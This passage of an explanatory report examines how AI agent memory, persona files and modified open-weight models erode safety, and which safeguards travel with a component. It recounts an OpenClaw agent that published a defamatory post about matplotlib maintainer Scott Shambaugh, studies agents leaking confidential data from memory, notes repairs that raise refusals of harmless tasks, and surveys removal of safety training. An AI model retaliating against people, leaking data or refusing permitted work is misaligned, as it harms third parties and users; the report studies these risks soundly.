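The control makes it likely that the content of the memories caused most of the decline in safety. All five models also became less safe in a simulated household, by between 2.6 and 8.9 percentage points. Retrieving more memories at once made GPT-4o less safe, although each memory was harmless. But some of the increase in unsafe results reflects greater competence. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which a memory had turned a safe result into an unsafe one, and found that some agents had previously failed only because their output was in the wrong format. This explained 39% of the cases for Claude in the household tests.

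Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless tasks more often. Several repairs to fine-tuned models have the same side effect.

Nora doesn't ask for malicious code, so experiments with innocent requests are more relevant to her. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another's records. Nora's assistant could similarly quote one client's confidential fee in a message to another client.

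It is hard to measure memory's effect on safety by counting mistakes over time, because the work changes too. The researchers ran an email agent on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron as the company approached collapse, and violations accumulated even for an agent with no memory. So they froze copies of the memory at different sizes and tested each copy with the same requests. They attributed unsafe behavior to the memory only if the agent was unsafe with it, safe without it, and had used unsafe material that they could trace to a stored note.

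Researchers tested eight memory designs in simulated offices, and for most of them the violation rate rose as memory grew. Designs that searched the whole history for related material reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that kept only the most recent items usually stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose requests that had already caused a violation in at least one design during a pilot. On randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose as memory grew. Shuffling the stored items mostly left the trend in place, so the amount of material seems to matter more than its order.

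Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar program with four models released in late 2025 and 2026. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had saved a note about a routine job, and following that note later could expose a password. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless memory. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and program, and no agent pointed out the problem. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. GPT-5.4 reached 10% in OpenClaw and 30% in the other program, a difference of only four tasks.

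The researchers tested a March 2026 version of OpenClaw, which had no layer for searching or summarising memory. OpenClaw now has both. The researchers associated the steepest increases with broad search and frequent summarising, so their results for the simulated offices may have become more relevant to OpenClaw.

### Undoing the change

If a bad note causes the trouble, deleting it should help. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that unsafe results dropped substantially once the researchers removed the altered memory. But Nora would first have to find the note, and it may not be in the file she is most likely to check.

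Tallam tested this with the two persona files. After the agent had built up memories under the decisive file, Tallam restored the careful one and kept the memories. The agent's score for decisive, caveat-free behaviour had risen from 2.0 at the start to 7.0 under the decisive file. After the restoration it was 5.4, so 3.4 points of the 5-point rise (68%) remained. The memories recorded a user who kept asking for speed and confidence, so the agent may have been following those preferences. Even so, anyone who read only the restored file would have expected a careful agent.

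An agent can also do the reverse and rewrite its description of itself without behaving differently. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation in which 25 agents revise their own written identities, therefore treats stated identity and behaviour as separate. Shortening the conversation does not reliably reset the model either. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 169 points in long coding sessions where the harness had summarised the earlier conversation, and found almost no average change in how far the model had drifted from its usual manner.

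When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references, not rules, their coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97% or more of the violations, but its other scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, so Nora might soon start ignoring it.

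### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw harmed Scott Shambaugh, who had never used it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that the project was receiving many poor contributions from coding agents, so it required a human who understood each change to take part. An account run by an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request.

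The agent's account replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh, and Willison (2026) reported this the next day. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post was about 1,100 words long and accused Shambaugh by name of "gatekeeping". Shambaugh considers the post defamatory and says it contained invented facts. An apology later appeared on the agent's blog, but the original post stayed online.

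The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's persona file in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and did not explain why the agent kept running for another six days.

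Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. Shambaugh is well informed but was also the target. The Shamblog shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which supports the first explanation. But the operator could have sent instructions at any point, and the public record covers only activity on GitHub. The operator later deleted the agent's machine, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), so the missing logs may never appear.

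### What produced the attack

If the operator's account is true, the idea of attacking Shambaugh came from the model. Nothing in the persona file mentions retaliation, and one of its few firm rules was "Don't be an asshole." The model also did the research and the writing, and made the errors. But the operator switched between several models from different companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Because no public log shows which model was running, nobody can now check whether a different one would also have attacked him.

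The persona file made a confrontation more likely. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to back down when it was right or let humans intimidate it. Every project the agent approached had maintainers whose job included rejecting code. Tallam's experiment makes it plausible that such lines affect decisions as well as tone, although it did not test anything like an attack on a person. The file also lacked the current template's line about checking before public actions, but the template exists in more than one version, so the omission doesn't prove that the operator deleted the line.

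It is unclear who wrote the file. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human wrote them, while others read like a model's writing. The operator couldn't say when two of the most combative lines had appeared. The agent had permission to edit the file and had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where it may have picked up some of its attitude. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent added others.

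The agent was able to publish the hostile text because the operator had given it a GitHub account and a website. The operator had also told it to blog often and had it schedule its own work. It was confined to an isolated machine, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about.

The operator described giving the agent very little guidance, mostly in messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. If the agent had needed approval before publishing anything about a named person, an attentive operator could have stopped the post, regardless of which model wrote it or who wrote the persona file.

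404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar case that followed in March, in which the banned agent wrote angry blog posts about the editors. The second case suggests that the matplotlib case was not a freak event, but two incidents cannot show how often agents respond this way.

### Whether the operator was the author

If the operator ordered the post, the operator was effectively its author. Responsibility is harder to assign in the case Shambaugh thinks likely, where someone wrote a few careless lines of instructions and a model produced the post without being ordered to.

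Saying the operator authored the attack goes too far, because the operator chose neither the target nor the accusations. The persona file was also fairly ordinary. Shambaugh himself finds it remarkable mainly for how tame it is, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Other people have probably written similar lines and got nothing worse than a rude assistant. If the agent added the most combative lines itself, the operator's mistake was failing to reread the file, which is a lesser fault than writing them.

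The operator is still responsible for a good deal. The same file would have been nearly harmless in an assistant that could only draft text for its user. But the operator connected the agent to a public website, sent it to strangers who would often reject its work, and told it not to ask before replying. Even without predicting this particular post, the operator could have foreseen that an unsupervised agent with those instructions might publish something unfair. Leaving the attack online is even harder to excuse, because by then the operator knew about it.

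A comment from the agent's account wrongly claimed in defence that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent except add a note to its prompt. The operator could have revoked the agent's access to GitHub, taken down the website or switched off the machine. A company that releases an open-weight model can do none of those things to a stranger's copy.

Nora would deserve less blame if her assistant sent one client's fee to another because of a note it had saved months earlier. She wrote no provocative instructions, and she may not know that the note exists. Asking her to read every file regularly would be unrealistic, and Tallam's result suggests that she could read the wrong one and feel reassured. It is more reasonable to expect her to approve outgoing messages, if her harness makes this easy to set up.

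## How hobbyists make, repackage and share modified models

Nora can read her assistant's memory and instructions, but its model came to her through people she has never met. A developer made the model, a hobbyist fine-tuned it, and a redistributor compressed the fine-tuned version into a format for home computers. Each published their version on a separate Hugging Face page. Nora's local app, which runs models on her computer, downloaded the compressed one.

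Hugging Face is a *registry*, a site that stores models and lets people search for and download them. It had 18 million individual users when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it, according to Fortune (2026). Ollama, a program for running models at home, has its own registry, from which users can download a model with a single command.

Most research on this chain concerns models often called uncensored, whose makers deliberately removed the safety training. These are easier to find than models that lost some safety by accident, because their makers usually advertise the change. Nora's model is not an uncensored one, but it was shared the same way, and some redistributors handle both kinds.

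### Makers and redistributors

The most detailed survey of this supply chain is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and collected everything that 15 prolific makers had published. They found 17,727 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and filter out the 30% that it classed as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original models with their safety training deliberately removed, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

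Most people who make these models do not also compress and redistribute them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 modifiers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the modifiers also redistributed. Most modifiers (61%) had published a single model. Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies.

The largest of the three published 2,905 copies. It takes requests from the public, so a user can ask for a model in a smaller format without contacting the person who made it. Another converts models of every kind, and uncensored ones are a small part of its catalogue of more than 26,000. The researchers saw no sign that modifiers and redistributors coordinate. A modifier's warning therefore reaches someone like Nora only if the redistributor copies it or she looks up the original page.

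Making an uncensored model used to require technical knowledge. In November 2025 a new tool automated the work, and average output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338. Many of these models are small enough to run on ordinary computers, and 41% of all the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the range that includes Nora's.

Companies also use this chain. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, paid a well-known modifier to make an uncensored one. Volunteers then published 73 compressed copies of it. Anyone writing a rule that exempted hobbyists would have to decide how to treat a hobbyist's model that a company had paid for, and a company's model that volunteers had repackaged.

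### Why deleting an original does not withdraw the model

A compressed copy contains the whole model and works without the original. If Hugging Face removes the original, the copies stay on other people's accounts, and Hugging Face has no control over copies in Ollama's registry. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of the uncensored models it identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

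10a Labs concludes that removing originals does little to reduce availability. This is probably right for popular models, but the evidence is weaker for the rest. Originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but other people had made about 1,800 copies of one modifier's 192 models, or more than nine per model. Everyone else's models averaged about two. 10a Labs doesn't report how many originals had no copies. Deleting an original with no copies would remove it from the site, though not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

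The researchers suggest that acting against a few large redistributors would have more effect than acting against modifiers. One of the three largest accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after they collected their data. They write that copies of its models persist elsewhere, but don't say how many. While an original remains online, anyone with the right software can compress it again. To withdraw a popular model, registries would need to remove the original and every copy at about the same time.

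### Why the totals differ

Other researchers have counted very different numbers of uncensored models, mainly because they define them differently. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 in data from July 2025. They started with models and datasets whose status they knew, then mapped how 17,104 models were related through training, merging, compression and copying. They used a neural network to classify each model as uncensored or not, based on these relationships and the model's description. This method can find an uncensored model that isn't described as one, if its maker trained it on a dataset known to be harmful.

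The study's definition covers any language model without proper safeguards, including models that never had safety training. Mistral-7B-v0.1, a plain pre-trained model from the French company Mistral, is therefore on the list, with almost 20 million downloads. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list were released in that form by their original developers. Those seven account for roughly 40% of all downloads in the study, so the download figures are a poor measure of how popular hobbyist-altered models are.

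*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories by searching for keywords, including "roleplay", which also describes many models whose makers did not alter the safety training. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 models with tags advertising the removal of safeguards.

| Source | Data from | Total | What the total includes |
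|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 models | Any model judged to lack safeguards, including some that never had them |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | 8,608 repositories | Language models matching keywords such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Models whose makers deliberately removed safety training |
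| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 models | Models with certain tags |

The originals and copies in the 10a Labs study add up to 11,635, very close to Lin and colleagues' total. This is a coincidence, because the two studies cover different periods and include different models. The table can't show whether the number of uncensored models rose or fell between 2025 and 2026.

Lin and colleagues also found that 1,916 of their models (16.5%) carried the label "Not-For-All-Audience". They treat the label as a sign that Hugging Face had flagged the model for breaking its content policy. But uploaders can add the label themselves, and a plain pre-trained model doesn't break any rule by lacking safety training, so the figure is a poor measure of how many violations Hugging Face misses.

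The 10a Labs figures come from a keyword search, which misses models whose pages use none of the keywords. GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The researchers also counted repositories, and several of these can hold the same model in different formats, so the 8,164 compressed copies represent far fewer distinct models. None of these studies was designed to count ordinary fine-tunes that lost some of their refusals by accident.

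There is better evidence that the deliberate changes work. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. In tests by Lin and colleagues, 84 of the models they had labelled uncensored answered 69% of harmful requests without refusing, while 22 models with safeguards answered 23%.

### What people build with uncensored models

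10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. It classed the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

The ambiguous group is very mixed. Of all the applications, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. A program that summarises court records might use an uncensored model because ordinary models refuse to discuss violent crimes, but a similar program could sort stolen files. The study has no category for harmless applications, so it does not measure how common they are.

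The figures also describe what people have published, which may differ from what people use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars between them, an average of seven each. Stars are only a rough sign of interest, but many of these projects probably have few users.

Application developers tend to choose models that are easy to install. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's registry offers it by default. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the tool that automated the removal of safety training appeared. 10a Labs concludes that a model has to be compressed and widely copied before many developers will use it. Sokhansanj's data partly contradict this, since uncompressed models were still the most downloaded. But downloads don't measure the number of users, because one user can download the same model many times,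 for instance on rented servers.

### What model creators think they owe

For *Policy or Community?* (2026), Kang, Lin and Hwang interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and share image models. Two were freelancers who took commissions. The other 17, who included a hair designer, a physiotherapist and several engineers, made models as a hobby. Most of the models produced anime characters, portraits or particular styles of clothing. In interviews lasting 75 to 90 minutes, the researchers showed each person rules based on those of Civitai, a large site for sharing image models.

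All 19 recognised that a model capable of producing sexual images of children, or realistic images of identifiable people, could cause further harm after its release. Twelve wanted platforms to act decisively against such models and thought creators shared the responsibility. The other seven had doubts about strict rules. They accepted that creators should prevent explicit harm but weren't confident they could vouch for their own models, because they had not trained the model they started from and could not see what users did with the result.

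Several creators considered themselves responsible for a model up to its release, and users responsible after that. One freelancer felt responsible for building a model safely and documenting it, but thought users should answer for how they used it. Another creator had found pornographic images that people had made with his model against his wishes. Creators wanted to trace such uses and block the people behind them, but they cannot do either once someone has downloaded a model.

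The creators disagreed more about what they owed to the people in the pictures. One man made models from photographs of footballers so that fans could create memes, and he considered a ban on depicting real people too restrictive. Another said that audiences wanted sexually or politically offensive images and that "ethics are boring". Many creators also trained on artwork taken from the web without confirming its licence. They tended to think this was fair because the model blended many images and rarely reproduced any single one.

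Creators took informal precautions. Some removed pictures of minors from their training data, blurred identifying details, or tested their models with words that users might misuse. One woman had come across harmful models while combining other people's work, so she tested each model before using it. Creators also wrote disclaimers about permitted uses and credit, but usually said little about how they had trained the model. Similarly, the language-model cards rarely mention safety.

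Community rules often mattered more to the creators than the platform's rules did. Fourteen of the 19 worked mainly through groups on the chat service Discord, where members tested one another's models and could expel someone for copying a member's work. Expulsion was a real threat because creators depended on these groups for help and reputation. But the groups did not strictly enforce rules against explicit harm unless it affected their own members, and outsiders whose photographs ended up in a training set had nobody in the group to complain to.

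Six creators shared models only in private channels, with people they trusted. This limits misuse by strangers, but a registry's moderators never see these models.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that these creators may not represent everyone who makes such models. People who make abusive models on purpose are unlikely to volunteer for an interview about responsibility, and those who did volunteer may have made their habits sound better than they are. Someone who fine-tunes a language model for better prose, as Nora's hobbyist did, has less reason to worry about depicting real people. But that hobbyist is just as uncertain about the original model and has just as little control over the modified one after release.

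### Rule changes on image-model sites

Models of real people became common on the image-model sites. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 model variants for making deepfakes, most of them on Civitai. These variants had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Many are adapters that make a general image model reproduce one person's face or body.

Civitai tightened its rules in 2025, mainly under pressure from payment companies. It first stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). The site still lost card payments from 23 May (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month it banned all models of real people, citing new laws in the United States and Europe as well as payment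 pressure (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Payment pressure also led a rival site, Tensor.Art, to temporarily restrict pornographic and celebrity models.

The ban shows persistence more directly than the 10a Labs figures do. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing their models, and users organised on Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face by July. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the material. After Transformer's reporter sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed some of the models but did not ban the accounts.

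Even so, the ban probably had some effect. The saved models were about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, although the two figures may cover different kinds of model and more copies may exist elsewhere. People also had to know about the archive or find a search tool for it, which casual visitors to Civitai were unlikely to do.

Payment companies can influence a site only if it relies on their services. According to a competitor's page, Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, Civitai split in April 2026 and moved its full catalogue and adult content to a separate site that accepts only cryptocurrency.

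Hugging Face has since come under pressure over its Spaces, small applications that visitors can run in a browser without downloading a model. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics examined the most widely used Spaces and created some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly all targeted women, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output.

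These figures count requests, some of which may have failed. They also come from image-editing tools, so they don't describe Hugging Face as a whole. Hugging Face can switch off the server a Space runs on, which makes a Space much easier to control than a downloaded model. AI Forensics later built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces that can produce such images. Two days after the original report, a US senator wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it reviews these tools before they go public (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

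### Reasons for making modified models

Many people who want fewer refusals have ordinary reasons. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and someone translating a crime novel needs a model willing to write a convincing murder. Novelists and people who play interactive fiction also complain about refusals. 10a Labs found 92 applications for adult role-play or storytelling.

After attackers broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. The incident is good evidence for the value of running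 models locally, but weaker evidence for removing safety training, because the model they used was unmodified.

Some people who modify models object to restrictions that have little to do with safety. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) describes removing limits on certain topics from two Chinese models to help researchers and journalists. The company says the models still refuse harmful requests. If so, they are uncensored in a much narrower sense than most of those in the 10a Labs study, although a keyword search would find both.

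Others think that the user, not the company that trained a model, should decide what it answers. The developer of a popular tool for removing safety training calls that training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Researchers also need modified models to study how refusals work and how easily they fail.

The harms are real too, though the evidence varies. Researchers have observed people trying to use image models to sexualise women and children without their consent. There is also good evidence that criminals are interested in modified language models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught others to build cheap substitutes for commercial crime tools. They also found 52 web applications running on such models, including some that offered sexual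 role-play involving children. It is much harder to show how many frauds or break-ins would have failed without these models.

The risks are greater with newer models. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its safety restrictions.

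Privacy, fiction and research are good reasons to let people modify models for their own use, but weaker reasons for a large registry to offer every modified model to everyone. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, similarly argues that criminals with enough skill can remove the safeguards themselves, but a public download makes the result available to everyone else. The case for modification hardly applies to a sexual model of a real person, who is harmed by it without benefiting.

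Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed for attacks on computer systems, but it is unclear how the company applies this to models that will answer anything. In October 2026 it removed one such model, which its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Similar models, including others by the same maker, were still available in November, and the company did not explain the difference in treatment when Stokel-Walker asked.

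## Safeguards and records that can travel with a component

Nobody can recall a published model, so a supplier who wants a safeguard to reach someone like Nora has to build it into the component or attach it before publication. Safeguards in the weights go wherever the model goes. Signatures and permission lists can travel with it too, but they have no effect until someone checks the signature or enforces the list.

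### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusals are easy to undo partly because the withheld knowledge is still in the model. With *pretraining data filtering*, the developer removes text about a dangerous subject before training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons. They tested the models with harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filter first searched each document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". If a document contained two or more, a small language model judged whether it was really about the target subject. The strictest version skipped that judgement and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing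 needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to answer without seeing a list of options, but their unrelated abilities did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected after pretraining.

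The test most relevant to Nora was fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles. This did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a leading alternative that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics. A hobbyist who trains on good prose is therefore unlikely to undo the filtering by accident, and a redistributor's rounding cannot supply facts the model never learned.

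Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a training run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 on rented hardware, for someone who already has suitable data and the skill to use it. Their own experiments used protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, lost the most, but restoring its ability cost at most about $80. Filtering therefore works mainly against people who lack the data or the skill, and Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much of an obstacle the need for data is.

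More precise filtering may work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A model trained on unfiltered data could match the medical ability of their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Matching a document-filtered model took about one-thirtieth.

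Another experiment tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. After training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered general questions. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as medical ones.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for niche topics or tendencies such as toxicity. A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied to it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An assistant that can search the web could find such passages itself, although its user could find them too. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied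 passage.

Filtering also does little to prevent the failures most likely in Nora's own system. An assistant needs only the ability to read and send mail to forward a client's contract to a stranger, and without that ability it would be useless to her.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied a similar method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. The launch announcement describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

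Moonshot then ran an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the removal. Developers rarely publish such comparisons. The effect was modest, and the released model is still very good at hacking and did better on the test than its predecessor. Hacking and ordinary programming rely on many of the same skills, and Casper and colleagues list such overlapping abilities as an open problem for filtering.

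Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that the company considers K3.1 Pro still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By that standard the release could be acceptable even at 81%, but the standard loosens each time a closed model improves.

### Knowledge that a developer can cut out

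Some researchers try to confine dangerous knowledge to particular weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before releasing the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests this by removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A developer could release the reduced model publicly and keep the full one for trusted users, the kind of control *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) aims for.

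This is harder to do with a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge out of an existing model's weights and into new, removable parts. Much of the knowledge remained after those parts were deleted, and removing it took a separate clean-up step.

### Training a model to resist later changes

Tamper-resistant training is meant to preserve a model's refusals whatever its next owner does to it. In one common approach, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning has less effect. Several tamper-resistant methods have failed independent tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) undid the refusals of all 21 open-weight models it tested, including five with added defences.

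Nora's hobbyist was not trying to remove anything, so the developer could take a simpler approach and publish a small set of safety examples with the weights, for fine-tuners to mix into their own data. Alssum and colleagues needed only 250 such examples in one experiment. This approach depends on the hobbyist's cooperation, but it is more promising than patching the model afterwards.

### Signatures, lineage and bills of materials

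Records do not make a component behave better, but they can help people downstream identify it and trace a fault to its source.

The basic tool is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash. To sign a model, the publisher combines the hashes of its files with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key issued exactly those files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released tools for signing models in 2025. The tools can link a signature to an existing online account, so a hobbyist could sign under a pseudonym without looking after a key for years.

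*Lineage metadata* records which models a model was built from. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the parent model and state whether the new one is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy. The site builds a family tree from these entries but relies on uploaders to fill them in correctly.

An *AI bill of materials* is a fuller, machine-readable list of ingredients. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for software, now have fields for models, training datasets and known limitations. If a developer announced a flaw in Nora's base model, her harness could search the list and warn her, provided every supplier had kept it up to date.

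| Record | Who vouches for it | After conversion to 4 bits | After a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Whoever published that exact file | No longer matches; the redistributor has to sign the new file | No longer matches; the person who merged the models has to sign the result |
| Lineage metadata | The uploader | Continues only if the redistributor names the parent | Complete only if the uploader names every parent |
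| AI bill of materials | Each supplier, for its own part | Needs a new entry for the conversion | Needs the lists for all the ingredients |

Suppose the developer signed Nora's base model. The hobbyist's fine-tune is a different file, so the hobbyist would have to sign it separately, and the redistributor would have to sign the 4-bit version. At best there would be three valid signatures, plus the hobbyist's and the redistributor's word that they each made their file from the one before. A technically skilled friend could check the redistributor's claim by repeating the conversion with the same software and settings and comparing the results. Checking the hobbyist's claim would mean repeating the training, which requires the data and rarely produces an identical file.

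An adapter keeps its records longer because it is a separate file. The developer's signature on the base model remains valid, and the adapter's author can sign the adapter. Once someone merges the two into one file, neither signature matches the merged file.

Merging several adapters can also destroy part of their content. He, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compress then Merge* that the sum of several adapters is usually too complex to fit into one adapter of the original size, so merging software has to permanently discard whatever doesn't fit. With a common method, the adapters that had made the smallest changes tended to lose the most accuracy. The researchers did not test safety adapters, but the same thing could happen to one, and a bill of materials would still correctly list it even though it no longer did much.

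When records are missing, the weights can still provide some evidence of a model's origin. Casper and colleagues describe inexpensive statistical tests of whether two models share an origin, which could help check the hobbyist's claim about the base model. Existing methods mostly assume a single parent, so they do not handle merges well. Developers can also build a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into a model. However, quantisation, fine-tuning or merging can make current watermarks in a model's output undetectable, and these same changes make lineage hard to follow.

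### Limits set by the harness

A *permission manifest* is a list, packaged with a skill, of everything the skill needs to access. The harness blocks any access that is not on the list. The manifest for Nora's invoice skill might allow it to read mail and write to one folder, but not to use the internet. Similarly, Deno, a program for running JavaScript, prevents scripts from reading files or using the network unless the user allows it.

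The common skill format has no equivalent. A useful manifest would need precise terms, such as particular folders and recipients, and the harness would have to enforce it with ordinary code. If an update required more access, the user would have to approve it again.

Accurate manifests would give the installation check that Wang and colleagues proposed better labels than text matching does. They would also support marketplace scanning, since a scanner could compare a skill's declared access with its code. They would not by themselves stop the leak between Nora's invoice and appointment skills, because each skill needs the access it declares.

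Defaults come with every copy of the harness and protect users who never open the settings. A cautious harness would start with the sandbox on and let the assistant draft messages but not send them. Later it might allow sending to people the user has written to before. This restriction would block a hidden instruction to forward Nora's mail to a stranger. It would not stop the assistant from quoting one client's fee to another, because both are known contacts, so Nora would still need to read those drafts. Cautious defaults also interrupt users more often.

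Isolation limits the damage when something else fails, but a sandboxed agent can still misuse any account the user has connected, as the attack on Scott Shambaugh showed. Nora could reduce this risk by giving her assistant a separate mailbox and forwarding only invoices and booking requests to it. A hidden instruction could then expose only those messages.

### Which methods are ready

Hashes, signatures and sandboxes are ordinary software practice, and assemblers can use them now wherever suppliers and harnesses support them. Among the methods that change the model itself, data filtering has the best evidence. Casper and colleagues' review lists 16 open problems, and several of the remaining ideas are far from practical use.

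One of these is *proof of training*, cryptographic evidence that a developer followed a particular process, such as leaving out certain data. It would let outsiders check a claim about filtering without seeing the data. But producing this proof for a model with billions of parameters currently takes far too much computing. Another idea is to publish a model in encrypted form, so that it works only with the developer's help. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Nora's has 8 billion. The reviewers expect both ideas to be useful only in niche cases, even if researchers overcome these problems.

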